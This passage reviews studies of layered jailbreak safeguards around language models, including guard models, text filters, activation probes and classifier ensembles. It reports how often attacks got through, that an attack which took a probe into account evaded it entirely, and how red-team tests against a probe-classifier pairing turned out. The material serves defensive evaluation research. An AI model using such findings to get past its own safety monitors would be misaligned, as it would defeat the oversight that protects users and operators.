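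*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured these correlations for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The safeguards included a separate guard model, a filter for improbable text and two probes. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, using the same 100 harmful requests. For the fifteen pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

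The safeguards failed together, but the experiment doesn't show that similarities between them, such as shared blind spots, were the cause. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above this level. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

When every safeguard saw the same 800 attack prompts, the filter and one of the probes blocked none. Because they agreed on every prompt, comparing them would not have flagged any of the attacks. The other probe separated plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful ones, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts from an attack that took the probe into account.

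When the safeguards were attacked together, more attacks got through than their separate scores predicted. Without the guard model, the remaining six let through 57% of attacks, compared with a predicted 47%. The guard model let through only 3% on its own, but a different kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. The study shows that combinations need to be tested against an attacker who targets the whole system, but its safeguards were different tools, not variants of one detector, and it did not test disagreement as an alarm.

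Scores on public test sets can also be misleading. *GuardNet* (2026) found that an ensemble of small networks detected jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.650 for a larger single classifier. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the guard model with the best overall accuracy scored 91% on public prompts and 34% on newly written ones. Neither result measures disagreement, since the first is about the ensemble's accuracy and the second is about single models.

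The best evidence for adding an ensemble member that needs little computation comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people's attempts to extract dangerous information. One detector was a linear probe of the protected model's internal values, which adds almost no computation. The other two were language models of different sizes, fine-tuned as classifiers. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. The larger classifier's scores also correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's.

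The testers then made about 198,000 live attempts on a system built on this pairing and found one serious vulnerability. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for an older system that also differed in other ways. The two members seem to differ usefully because the probe reads internal values and the classifier reads text. Five copies of the probe with different random seeds would all read the same values, so they would probably add much less. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the two scores and didn't test whether a gap between them is a sign of attack.
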